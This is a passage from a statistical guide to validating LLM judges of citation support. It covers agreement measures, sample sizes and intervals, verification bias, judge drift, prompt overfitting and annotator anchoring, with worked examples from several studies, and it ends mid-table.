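Only the formula for quadratic-weighted kappa includes the squared difference between the averages. In the example, both variances and the covariance are 1.04, so quadratic-weighted kappa is 2.08 / (2.08 + 1), or about 0.68. A shift of half a level would give 0.89, and two levels would give 0.34. When r is positive, quadratic-weighted kappa equals r if the two raters have the same average and variance, and is lower otherwise. If a paper reports both for the same scores and r is much higher, the judge is probably shifting or stretching the scale.

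Quadratic weights penalize near misses only lightly. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge graded 135 answers on a five-level scale and matched the combined score of five experts on only 66.7% of them. Quadratic-weighted kappa was still 0.84, because all but two of the judge's scores were within one level of the experts' combined score. Kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.74 to 0.90, so the judge agreed with the experts about as closely as they agreed with one another. But someone who needs the exact level would get the wrong one a third of the time.

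Warrens (2012), in *Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa*, shows a more surprising problem. If a scale has an odd number of levels and one rater uses the levels symmetrically (the top as often as the bottom, and so on), quadratic-weighted kappa does not depend on how often the raters agree on the middle level. On a three-way support scale, the middle level is partial support. In one of his examples, Warrens starts with 29 items and then adds items that both raters put in the middle:

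| Items both raters put in the middle | All items | Exact agreement | Kappa | Linear-weighted kappa | Quadratic-weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 45% | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 21 | 50 | 68% | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 71 | 100 | 84% | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The added items reduce observed and expected disagreement in the same proportion, so their ratio stays the same. Warrens recommends linear weights for reporting a single figure. He also cites earlier work showing that quadratic-weighted kappa tends to rise with the number of categories, which makes a value from a five-level scale hard to compare with one from a three-level scale. Weighted kappa still depends on base rates. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that changes in how common each class is can alter both observed and expected disagreement.

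### Four statistics from one table

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 language models answer 222 clinical questions and back each claim with word-for-word quotes from medical guidelines. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, assessed how much of each claim the quotes supported. One model wrote that a patient should be advised about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks' gestation. The quote mentions the dose but not when to start, so it only partially supports the claim.

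Two of the paper's authors labelled 70 claim-quote pairs without seeing the judge's verdicts. In the table below, "Neither" means the quotes neither supported nor contradicted the claim.

| | Judge: full | Judge: partial | Judge: neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1: full | 30 | 4 | 0 | 34 |
| Annotator 1: partial | 0 | 26 | 2 | 28 |
| Annotator 1: neither | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 10 | 70 |

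The labels match on 64 of the 70 pairs, so exact agreement is 91.4%. The row and column totals give an expected agreement of (34 × 30 + 28 × 30 + 8 × 10) / 70² = 39.6%. Kappa is therefore (0.914 − 0.396) / (1 − 0.396) = 0.86.

For quadratic-weighted kappa, each of the six disagreements is one level apart and has a weight of 1, so observed disagreement is 6/70, or 0.086. Expected disagreement is 0.959, mainly because independent raters would often disagree by two levels, with one choosing "full" and the other "neither", which has a weight of 4. Weighted kappa is 1 − 0.086/0.959 = 0.91.

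Pearson's r requires numeric scores, here 2 for full support, 1 for partial support and 0 for neither. The variance is 0.462 for the annotator's scores and 0.490 for the judge's, and their covariance is 0.437. The paper does not report r, but these figures give r = 0.437 / √(0.462 × 0.490) = 0.92.

All four results look good, but none shows that the judge was stricter than the annotator in all six disagreements. If the judge had been more lenient in three of the six, with two disagreements in each direction between "full" and "partial" and one in each direction between "partial" and "neither", exact agreement, kappa and weighted kappa would be the same to two decimal places, and r would be 0.91 instead of 0.92. But the judge and the annotator would have found the same number of fully supported claims, whereas in the real sample the judge found 30 and the annotator 34.

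The second annotator's labels show the same pattern:

| | Annotator 1 and judge | Annotator 2 and judge | Annotators 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 91.4% | 88.6% | 91.4% |
| Kappa | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Pearson's r | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Disagreements | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Direction | judge stricter in all 6 | judge stricter in all 8 | annotator 2 stricter in 2, annotator 1 in 4 |

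(The paper heads the table for the two annotators "Annotator 2 against Judge", but its totals match those of the annotators.)

The annotators' kappa with each other is 0.85, so the judge agrees with annotator 1 about as well as annotator 2 does. But the annotators disagree with each other in both directions, while the judge's disagreements with them go in only one. Whenever the judge labeled a pair "full", both annotators agreed. Of the 40 pairs to which it gave a lower label, annotator 1 considered four fully supported and annotator 2 six. The judge may be too strict or the annotators too lenient, but either way, using this judge will produce a lower share of fully supported claims than using these annotators.

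Annotator 2's results also show how heavily quadratic weights penalize a large disagreement. The judge chose "neither" for one pair that annotator 2 considered fully supported. If it had chosen "partial", weighted kappa would be 0.88 instead of 0.83, while ordinary kappa would still be 0.81.

### Testing correlation first and kappa second

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz et al., 2025) argues that LLM judges should pass a kappa test as well as a correlation test. Its judges graded the accuracy of answers, not citations, by comparing each answer with a reference answer. Three people graded the same 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1.

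Of 54 language models, 36 passed the first test, which required an r of at least 0.80 with the average human score. For the second test, Han and colleagues grouped each judge with the three annotators and computed kappa for every pair. A judge failed if its average kappa with the annotators was more than one standard deviation below the annotators' average kappa with each other. Twenty-seven judges passed, four of them with an average kappa more than one standard deviation above the human average. Han and colleagues say these four could be more reliable than people, or they could be oversimplifying difficult cases.

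The nine judges that failed the second test had kappas between 0.71 and 0.75, above the customary threshold of 0.70. The pass mark varied slightly from judge to judge, so Mixtral-8x7B failed with a kappa of 0.754 while Qwen2.5-32B passed with 0.753.

To explain why correlation is not enough, Han and colleagues describe a judge that consistently scores 0.3 points too low and has an r of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. The argument is sound, but the judge is hypothetical, and none of the 54 real judges resembled it. The 27 judges that passed both tests all had an r of at least 0.826, and the nine that failed the second test, on kappa, had an r of at most 0.823. Raising the correlation threshold to 0.825 would therefore have selected the same judges without computing kappa. The kappa test would be more useful in a group that included an otherwise good judge that consistently scored much too high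 or too low.

### The spread of the sample

The same judge can have a high r on one sample and a low r on another, even if its errors are equally large on both. Suppose the judge's score is the human score plus a random error with a standard deviation *e*, and the human scores have a standard deviation *s*. Then

r = *s* / √(*s*² + *e*²)

If the judge's error is 0.8 points and the human scores vary by 1.2 points, r is 0.83. If nearly all the citations are good and the human scores vary by only 0.4 points, r drops to 0.45. The judge is just as accurate, but r is lower because the citations differ less in quality.

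Researchers can raise r by choosing a varied sample. In *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026), a person checked 40 of GPT-5's answer-quality scores, selected to include high, medium and low ones. The researchers left out cases the person had marked as uncertain and found an r of 0.72. A random sample would probably have contained fewer extreme cases. The paper treats GPT-5's scores as useful for comparisons but not as absolute truth.

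Zhang, Chen and colleagues also selected their 70 pairs by the judge's label: 30 fully supported, 30 partially supported and 10 neither. "Neither" made up 14% of this sample but only 1.7% of the judge's 7,049 verdicts on the 14 models. The table for annotator 1 can be reweighted to match the full set of verdicts if we assume that each judge label is wrong as often there as in the sample. This raises exact agreement from 91% to 94% and kappa from 0.86 to 0.88, but lowers weighted kappa from 0.91 to 0.89 and r from 0.92 to 0.90. Clear failures raise weighted kappa and r the most, and they are much rarer in the full set.

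Correlations from different studies are hard to compare. Li and colleagues found correlations between judges and medical experts ranging from 0.40 to 0.94 across 13 studies, with a median of 0.69. The studies differed in what they graded, and ten reported Pearson's r while three reported Spearman's. A judge with an r of 0.80 on an easy, varied sample could be worse than one with an r of 0.60 on borderline cases.

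### Coarse scales and tied scores

Pearson's r depends on the numbers that researchers assign to the labels. Scoring full, partial and no support as 2, 1 and 0 treats the two steps as equally large, although the difference between full and partial support might matter more or less to a reader than the difference between partial and no support.

With only two labels, r falls when bad citations are rare, much as kappa does. For the earlier judge, which catches 80% of bad citations and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, r is 0.76 when half the citations are bad and 0.43 when 2% are bad. The corresponding kappas are 0.75 and 0.36.

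A five-point scale is finer, but raters may use mostly one end of it. In CiteEval (Xu et al.), 62% of the human ratings were 5 and 10% were 1. Each statement's human score was the average of three blind ratings, which reduces the random error that would otherwise lower the Pearson correlation. The paper's best automatic grader, built on GPT-4o, had a Pearson correlation of 0.731 with these scores but a Spearman correlation of only 0.559.

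The distribution of ratings probably explains the difference. The 1s are only a tenth of the ratings, but they are so far from the average of about 4.2 that they account for 62% of the total squared distance from it. If a judge gave a 1 to exactly those statements that people rated 1, and a 5 to everything else, it could not tell a 2 from a 5. Yet on this distribution its Pearson correlation would be 0.83, higher than the real grader's. Its Spearman correlation would be 0.61, because ranks give the extreme scores less influence. A judge can therefore have a good Pearson correlation on such data without being able to distinguish poor citations from excellent ones, provided it recognises the worst.

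Some of the worst cases may also be very easy to recognise, because a judge can spot a missing citation without reading a source. The 0.731 correlation comes from what Xu and colleagues call the "Full" scenario, where a statement that needs a citation but has none gets a low rating. When the researchers excluded uncited statements, the grader's correlation fell to 0.469. An older grader based on entailment, the method used in ALCE, fell from 0.409 to 0.227. The 0.469 figure is the more relevant measure of how well the grader evaluates citations that are present.

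### Single citations, answers and systems

The correlation also depends on whether each data point is one statement, one answer or one system. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) lists studies that compare judges with people on individual ratings and others that compare rankings of whole systems. A high correlation at one level does not guarantee one at another.

In the Full scenario, the CiteEval grader had a Pearson correlation of 0.668 for whole responses, lower than its 0.731 for statements. With uncited statements excluded, the correlation was higher for responses (0.502) than for statements (0.469). Averaging over statements cancels some of the judge's random errors, which raises r, but it also makes the human scores less varied, which lowers r. The four models whose answers people rated write only about two statements per response on the benchmark's full test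 set, so there is little averaging to produce either effect.

The effect can be much larger when each data point is an average over hundreds of claims. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also ran Grok 4.3 as an alternative judge on the same claims as DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The two judges' kappa on individual claims was 0.65. But when each judge's results were reduced to the share of claims it considered fully supported for each of the 14 models, the correlation between the judges was 0.98. Kappa and r are different statistics, but most of this gap probably comes from averaging, because disagreements about individual claims partly cancel out and the models differ widely in quality.

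The 0.98 correlation shows only that two LLM judges agree with each other, and it doesn't reflect a large difference in their ratings. On average across the models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash rated 54% of the claims as fully supported, while Grok 4.3 rated only 43% that way.

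## What a small sample can settle

Many of the human checks described so far cover 200 items or fewer. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), one of several recent papers on the statistics of such checks, notes that researchers typically do not justify the size of their validation samples. A second sample of the same size would give somewhat different figures. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples.

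### Intervals for 50, 100 and 200 citations

Suppose a judge matches people on 40 of 50 randomly chosen citations. The Wilson interval for its true agreement runs from 67% to 89%. If *p* is the observed share, *n* the number of citations and *z* is 1.96, the interval is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The textbook alternative, the Wald interval, is *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here it gives 69% to 91%, close to the Wilson interval, but it is unreliable when agreement is high. If the judge matches people on all 50 citations, the Wald interval runs from 100% to 100%, which leaves out all sampling uncertainty, while the Wilson interval runs from 93% to 100%. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated samples of fewer than 50 texts with high true rates and found that the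 Wald interval sometimes captured the true value only 60% of the time or less. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small evaluations. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, were too narrow in nearly every setting tested, and advises against them below 100 items.

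For kappa, a simple large-sample method divides the standard error of exact agreement by the room left above chance:

standard error of kappa = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the same judge's expected agreement is 50%, its kappa is 0.60, with a standard error of 0.057 / 0.5 = 0.11. The interval is 0.60 ± 0.22, or 0.38 to 0.82. This treats expected agreement as known, although it is also estimated from the sample.

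The usual 95% confidence interval for Pearson's r is based on Fisher's transformation. The method converts r to ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], adds and subtracts 1.96/√(*n* − 3), and converts the two ends back. For an r of 0.80 on 50 citations, the interval is 0.67 to 0.88. The method assumes that the scores are roughly normally distributed, so it is less reliable when most ratings are 5s.

| Citations | Exact agreement of 80% (Wilson) | Kappa of 0.60 (large-sample) | r of 0.80 (Fisher) |
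|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 67% to 89% | 0.38 to 0.82 | 0.67 to 0.88 |
| 100 | 71% to 87% | 0.44 to 0.76 | 0.72 to 0.86 |
| 200 | 74% to 85% | 0.49 to 0.71 | 0.74 to 0.84 |

Quadrupling the number of labels roughly halves the width of the confidence interval. Even with 200 citations, kappa is uncertain by 0.11 in each direction, far more than the gap between the thresholds of 0.667 and 0.70 that different studies use. Reducing the uncertainty to the size of that gap would take roughly 2,000 citations. A sample of 50 can show that a judge is much better than chance, but not whether it is mediocre or very good.

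### How many of the citations are bad

The intervals for exact agreement use every citation in the sample, but the interval for the catch rate uses only the unsupported ones, and there may be very few. Suppose a random sample of 50 contains six unsupported citations and the judge flags all six. The observed catch rate is 100%, but the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval runs from 54% to 100%. A judge that catches only 54% of unsupported citations would still catch six out of six about 2.5% of the time, because 0.54⁶ is 0.025. The lower limit would be 29% if the judge caught three out of three, and 83% if it caught 20 out of 20.

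Anglin calculates how many cases a study needs for an interval of a given width, and stresses that for recall (here, the catch rate) only the cases that people marked positive count. The first column of figures below comes from those calculations. The other columns show how large a random sample would have to be to contain that many bad citations on average, which is the first figure divided by the base rate.

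| True catch rate and margin | Bad citations needed | Labels needed if 50% are bad | If 10% are bad | If 2% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, within 10 points | 61 | 122 | 610 | 3,050 |
| 80%, within 5 points | 245 | 490 | 2,450 | 12,250 |
| 90%, within 10 points | 40 | 80 | 400 | 2,000 |
| 90%, within 5 points | 145 | 290 | 1,450 | 7,250 |

General advice on sample size can be misleading when bad citations are rare. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each system or condition when researchers use the labels to correct a judge's average scores. That may be enough for an average, but if 5% of citations are bad, a random sample of 30 has about a 21% chance of containing none. Such a sample could not be used to test whether the judge catches bad citations.

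The false-flag rate is much easier to measure than the catch rate, because most citations are good. The sample of 50 has 44 good citations for estimating the false-flag rate and six bad ones for estimating the catch rate.

### Sampling by the judge's own verdict

Researchers often label equal numbers of citations that the judge flagged and passed, so that the sample contains more bad ones. *LLMpedia* (2026), a study of an encyclopedia generated from a language model's own knowledge, did this with three verdicts. Its sample had 33 claims that the judge called supported by Wikipedia, 33 that it called refuted and 33 for which it found the evidence insufficient. Experts, who could see the verdicts, labelled 37 claims supported, 24 refuted and 38 insufficient. Those totals are not estimates for the whole encyclopedia, where the judge's three verdicts may be far from equally common.

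A small invented example shows what this kind of sampling does to the results. A judge has graded 1,000 citations, flagging 100 and passing 900. People label 50 from each group:

| | Labelled | Bad, according to people | Citations in the full set | Estimated bad in the full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged | 50 | 40 | 100 | 80 |
| Judge passed | 50 | 5 | 900 | 90 |
| Total | 100 | 45 | 1,000 | 170 |

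In the sample, the judge flagged 40 of the 45 bad citations, an apparent catch rate of 89%. But each labelled flag stands for two citations in the full set, and each labelled pass stands for 18. After reweighting, there are 80 bad citations among the flags and 90 among the passes, so the judge caught 80 of 170, or 47%. Most of the other measures change too:

| Measure | Raw sample | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|
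| Base rate | 45% | 17% |
| Catch rate | 89% | 47% |
| False-flag rate | 18% | 2% |
| Exact agreement | 85% | 89% |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.53 |

The share of flags that are right, 80%, needs no reweighting, because all the citations in that calculation come from one group.

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when patients who screen positive are more likely to get the definitive test. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, it usually makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients, 100 of whom have abnormal scans. Doctors biopsy 75 of those 100 and find disease in 50. They biopsy only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find disease in five. The raw sensitivity is 50 out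 of 55, or 91%, but reweighting the results to the full size of each group lowers it to 57%.

Reweighting removes the bias, but the estimate still depends on a handful of cases. In the Cronin and Vickers example, finding one diseased patient among the 40 with normal scans instead of two would raise the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%, and finding none would raise it to 100%. In the citation example, five bad citations among 50 passes are consistent with a true share from 4% to 21%. Across 900 passes, that is 39 to 192 missed citations and a catch rate from 67% down to 29%. Even if the annotators had found none, the true share could be as high as 7% and the catch rate as low as 56%.

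A study that reports a catch rate from a sample like this should therefore give the weights and the number of bad citations found among those the judge passed. Labeling more of the passed citations is usually the best way to make the estimate more precise, even though nearly all of them will be fine.

### Two checks of one judge

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Zain Naboulsi validated a judge twice, with very different samples. The judge decides whether a cited work exists, and its prompt excludes grading whether the work supports the claim. The results therefore don't show how well a judge can assess support, but the sampling problems are the same.

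In the main study's pipeline, software first looked up 40,840 citations in databases such as Crossref and PubMed. The judge, a language model with web search, then checked the 31,980 that the software had labeled fabricated or unverifiable. The pipeline accepted the rest as real.

For the first check, Naboulsi labelled 50 citations from a pilot study without seeing the pipeline's verdicts. The pipeline matched 48 of the labels, and this 96% match rate (Wilson interval 87% to 99%) was above the required 90%. But 44 of the 50 citations were real, so answering "real" every time would have scored 88%.

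Naboulsi compared the two with McNemar's test, which uses only the citations that one method gets right and the other gets wrong. If neither method is better, these should split about evenly. The test gave a *p* of 0.125, which is above the usual cutoff of 0.05. This means that if neither method were better, a split at least this uneven would still occur one time in eight.

The *p*-value also shows how many fabrications the pipeline caught. The pipeline had four more right answers than the always-real rule, and a *p* of 0.125, which is 2 × (½)⁴, means that they differed in correctness on only four citations, with the pipeline right on all four. The pipeline was therefore right about all 44 real citations but only four of the six fabricated ones. Its catch rate was 67%, with an exact interval from 22% to 96%, although its overall accuracy was 96%.

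With only six fabrications among its 50 citations, the sample could hardly have shown clearly whether the judge was better than the always-real rule, which approves everything. A perfect judge would have beaten the rule on six citations and lost on none, for a *p* of 0.03. With five fabrications, even a perfect judge would have had a *p* of 0.06, so by this test a sample with five or fewer can never show that a judge is better than the rule. The same 50 citations were enough to settle whether the judge improved on the database software. That question was easier because the software alone matched only 46% of the labels (interval 33% to 60%).

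For the second check, Naboulsi labelled 150 citations from the main study, again without seeing the verdicts. The sample came from four groups and contained 73 fabrications. When the sample was weighted to match the full set, the pipeline's accuracy was 0.72, compared with 0.55 for always answering "real". The pipeline got 57 citations right that the always-real rule got wrong, and 21 wrong that the rule got right (*p* = 0.00006). Its recall and precision on fabrications were both 0.78.

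The drop from 96% to 72% does not mean that the judge got worse, since different models wrote the answers in the main study and fabrications were far more common there. The second check is more informative because it has 73 fabrications instead of six. In that check, the interval for the judge's catch rate is 67% to 86%.

That catch rate is probably still a little high for the study as a whole. The figure and its interval both match a raw count of 57 out of 73, so Naboulsi does not seem to have applied the weights used for accuracy. The pipeline's misses included eight fabrications among 20 sampled citations that it had accepted without running the judge. Such citations made up 13% of the sample but 22% of the study.

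Those 20 citations also show that a small sample can be enough when the problem is large. In the pilot, about 4% of the citations that the software accepted as real were not, which was below a limit of 8%. In the main study, eight of the 20 were not real, or 40%. The interval is wide, from 22% to 61%, but all of it is well above the limit. Naboulsi then had the judge check 6,852 of the accepted citations, and it classified 27% of them as fabricated. Among answers with citations, the share containing at least one fabrication rose from 51% to 56%.

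One annotator, Naboulsi, assigned all the labels in both checks, so there is no measure of how often a second person would have agreed.

### A judge that changed during the run

A validation result also applies only to the period it sampled. Naboulsi went through the judge's 31,980 verdicts in the order it had produced them and found that they changed partway:

| Citations, in order | Judged real | Judged fabricated | Judged unverifiable | No search effort recorded |
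|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 16,500 | 46% | 37% | 17% | 1.6% |
| Next 7,500 | 37% | 49% | 14% | 12.9% |
| Last 7,980 | 43% | 50% | 7% | 1.1% |

The mix of models, questions and prompts was nearly the same in all three periods, so a change in that mix does not explain the shift. Reduced searching does not fully explain it either. The judge searched less in the second period, but when its searching recovered in the third, the share of citations it judged fabricated stayed at about 50%.

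The human labels are too few to show how much accuracy changed. The judge was right on 86% of 71 sampled citations from the first period and 73% of 30 from the second. The difference is 13 points, with an interval from −5 to 30, so accuracy may have fallen sharply or not at all.

Naboulsi got better evidence by having the judge re-evaluate 500 citations from the first two periods with identical prompts. After weighting, about 17% of verdicts changed for the first period and 16% for the second. Only nine of the 500 citations moved between "real" and "fabricated". Most of the changes were to or from "unverifiable", including 29 first-period citations that changed from "unverifiable" to "fabricated". Judging the same citations twice separates changes in the judge from differences between citations. It needs no new human labels, but it can't show which verdict was right.

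Validating this judge on only the first 16,500 citations would have given no warning that the share judged fabricated would later rise by 12 points. Drawing the validation sample from the whole run avoids this problem, as long as the sample is large enough to compare different periods.

### Several claims from one answer

The interval formulas assume that citations are independent. But claims in the same answer often share a source and a topic, so a judge that misreads one is more likely to misread another. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how strongly the judge's errors cluster by answer. It is 0 if they don't cluster, and 1 if the judge gets either every claim right or every claim wrong in each answer.

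With *m* claims from each answer, the standard correction is

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

effective sample size = *n* / design effect

If annotators label 10 claims from each of 10 answers, and the correlation between claims within an answer (ρ) is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The 100 claims then carry about as much information as 36 independent ones. At 80% agreement, the 95% Wilson interval widens from 71–87% to 64–90%.

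Large groups can greatly reduce the effective sample size even when the correlation is low. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the example of test prompts in groups of 25 with a correlation (ρ) of 0.1, where the effective sample size is 29% of the nominal one. It also warns that putting the effective sample size into a formula for independent items is an approximation.

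With only ten answers, the estimate of how much answers vary is also imprecise. Anglin adjusts for this by multiplying the effective sample size by (1.96/*t*)², where *t* is the equivalent of 1.96 for small samples. For ten answers, *t* is 2.26, which reduces the effective sample size from 36 to 27 and widens the interval to 62–91%. In Anglin's simulations with 20 people who each wrote about 30 texts, one type of 95% interval captured the true value 93.0% of the time without this second adjustment and 94.7% with it.

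Researchers can also calculate a clustered standard error directly from the scores, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends, without choosing a value for ρ. But *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that clustered standard errors are too small when there are few clusters, and that pilot studies are usually too small to estimate ρ well. It is safer to spread the labels across more answers. With the same ρ of 0.2, two claims from each of 50 answers are worth 83 independent claims instead of 36. The annotators label the same number of claims but have to read more sources.

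Running the judge repeatedly on the same citations adds even less information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate each item ten times and found that, on one benchmark, the ten ratings carried only as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ones. Ten runs over 50 citations measure the judge's consistency, but they can't replace 500 labelled citations.

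### Tuning on the validation sample

A judge's agreement with people will look too high if the researchers used the same labels to improve its prompt. Suppose a team tests ten prompts on the same 50 citations, and each prompt truly agrees with people 80% of the time. If the prompts' errors are unrelated, the best of the ten will score about 88% on average. On new citations, its average will be 80%. Real prompts for the same model make many of the same errors, so the inflation from picking the best is usually smaller, but repeatedly rewording a prompt to fix particular mistakes can add to it.

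Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, show how much this can matter. They had nine language models turn structured facts into sentences in four languages, and used LLM judges to score from 1 to 5 how faithful the sentences were to the facts. The task resembles grading support, with a set of facts in place of a cited passage. The researchers labelled 540 outputs and repeatedly adjusted the judge prompt to bring DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview closer to those labels. After fixing the prompt, they labelled another 108 outputs and tested five judge configurations on both samples:

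| Judge | Weighted kappa, 540 tuning items | Weighted kappa, 108 held-out items |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.56 | 0.35 |

All five judges used the same prompt, but only DeepSeek, the model the researchers had used to tune it, did much worse on the new items. Kochelka and colleagues take this as a sign that the prompt was overfitted to the items used for tuning. The other judges' steady results support this explanation, since harder items would probably have lowered their scores too.

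The size of the drop is less certain. If weighted kappa varies between samples about as much as a correlation does, the held-out figure of 0.35 has an interval of roughly 0.17 to 0.51. Chance therefore probably doesn't explain the whole drop, but it could explain a good part of it. DeepSeek's exact agreement fell only from 55% to 48%, which could easily be chance in a sample of 108.

Arawjo warns that informal changes, such as rewording the prompt after looking over a few disagreements, also count as tuning. The remedy is to set aside a random sample of citations before anyone looks at the results, and to use it only once the prompt is final. Choosing between judges is also tuning, so the chosen judge needs to be scored on a fresh sample.

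Kochelka and colleagues used Kimi K3 for their main results. It scored sentences based on deliberately false facts 0.05 points lower than sentences based on true ones. When DeepSeek scored the same sentences, the difference was 0.18.

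## Blinding and errors in the human labels

A judge's measured agreement with human annotators depends on the annotators as well as the judge. If annotators saw the judge's verdicts before choosing their labels, some of the agreement may come from copying. Blinding addresses this problem but not careless reading, which makes a good judge look worse than it is.

### Three things to hide from annotators

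Hiding the judge's verdict from annotators prevents anchoring, the tendency to settle on the first plausible answer one sees. Hiding which system wrote the answer prevents reputation bias, since annotators may judge citations more leniently when they come from a well-known product or their own team's system. Hiding the hypothesis prevents expectation bias, since annotators who know the new system is supposed to cite better may settle doubtful cases in its favor.

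A study can blind its annotators in one way but not in others. The annotators for *Verifiable by Construction* did not see the judge's verdicts, but they wrote the paper and so knew what it was testing. The same goes for Naboulsi, who labelled the citations in his own study of fabricated references.

*Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) describes a TREC resource for comparing LLM judges that can replace team and system names with anonymous identifiers. The resource also hides the human labels from the judges' developers until the evaluation is over. Removing names may not be enough if a system has a recognizable style, and in one published check, passage length weakened the blinding.

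Blinding stops annotators from copying the judge's verdict, but they can still misread a passage. They can also make the same mistake as the judge, because both work from the same shortened passage, the same vague definition of "partial support" and much of the same background knowledge.

### What happens when annotators see the verdict

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured anchoring in a pre-registered experiment with 410 annotators. The main task was to assign themes to 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about health and vaccines. Five people labelled each quote without help. Other groups of five labelled the same quotes with GPT-4's suggestions, shown as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as answers already highlighted.

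Annotators adopted many of the suggestions, which significantly changed the distribution of labels. The language model's measured performance also rose significantly when the researchers scored it against the assisted labels. Annotators took 66 to 79 seconds per quote with GPT-4's help and 54 without it, although an extra question about the suggestions may account for some of the difference. Those with suggestions felt more confident and failed the basic comprehension checks about as often as the others, so a researcher relying on either measure would not have noticed that the suggestions had changed the labels.

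Annotators can often defend several different answers about the themes of a conversation. They usually have less room for opinion about whether a passage supports a sentence, so anchoring may be weaker for citations, but the line between partial and full support can be just as debatable.

### The TREC 2024 support study

The largest such comparison for citations is the TREC 2024 study described earlier, in which Thakur and colleagues had NIST assessors and GPT-4o grade the same pairs. It covered 45 submissions from competing teams on 36 topics. On 22 topics (6,742 pairs), the assessors graded without seeing GPT-4o's label. On the other 14 (4,165 pairs), they saw the label and could keep or change it, which the researchers call post-editing.

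Working from scratch, the assessors chose the same label as GPT-4o 56% of the time:

| Share of 6,742 pairs | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor: full | 30.4% | 8.9% | 1.5% | 40.8% |
| Assessor: partial | 9.8% | 11.9% | 2.8% | 24.5% |
| Assessor: none | 5.9% | 15.1% | 13.7% | 34.7% |
| Total | 46.1% | 35.9% | 18.0% | 100% |

With GPT-4o's label in view, they chose the same one 72.1% of the time. The paper gives no kappa for these comparisons, but the label totals are enough to calculate it. Expected agreement is 33.9% from scratch and 35.4% with post-editing, so

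kappa from scratch = (0.560 − 0.339) / (1 − 0.339) = 0.33

kappa with post-editing = (0.721 − 0.354) / (1 − 0.354) = 0.57

A team that showed its annotators the verdicts could report the second figure and appear to have a much better judge.

The 16-point gap between the two conditions does not isolate the effect of anchoring, because the conditions covered different topics and the 14 post-edited topics may have been easier. Each topic supplied about 300 pairs, so a few unusual topics can change the totals substantially. If the intraclass correlation within topics were only 0.05, the 95% interval for the gap would run from roughly 9 to 23 points.

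The figures do allow a partial check. GPT-4o labelled both sets in the same way, and it gave fewer "partial" labels on the post-edited topics (32% against 36%). Those are the labels that assessors are least likely to share. Applying the from-scratch agreement rates to the post-edited mix of GPT-4o's labels raises overall agreement only from 56% to 57%, so the mix explains very little. Most of the gap comes from higher agreement within each label:

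| GPT-4o's label | Assessor agreed, from scratch | Assessor agreed, label visible |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 66% | 76% |
| Partial support | 33% | 59% |
| No support | 76% | 84% |

The increase is largest for partial support, where a suggestion is hardest to reject outright. The share of pairs that GPT-4o labeled "full" and the assessor labeled "none" hardly changed, at 5.9% when assessors labeled from scratch and 6.3% with post-editing. Thakur and colleagues conclude that assessors tended to accept GPT-4o's label unless it was an obvious mistake. Anchoring would produce this pattern, although easier topics could also produce some of it.

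GPT-4o also tended to give higher labels than the assessors. When the assessors worked from scratch, their label was lower than GPT-4o's on 30.8% of pairs and higher on 13.2%. With full, partial and no support worth 1, 0.5 and 0, GPT-4o's labels average 0.64 and the assessors' average 0.53. If only "no support" counts as a flag, GPT-4o flagged about 40% of the citations that the assessors flagged and 7% of the rest. If "partial support" also counts, those figures rise to 73% and 25%.

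Despite these differences, GPT-4o and the assessors ranked the competing systems in similar orders. Kendall's tau measures this by checking every pair of systems. It is 1 if both rankings put every pair in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders. The shorter conference version, *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), gives these values:

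| | From scratch | Post-editing |
|---|---|---|
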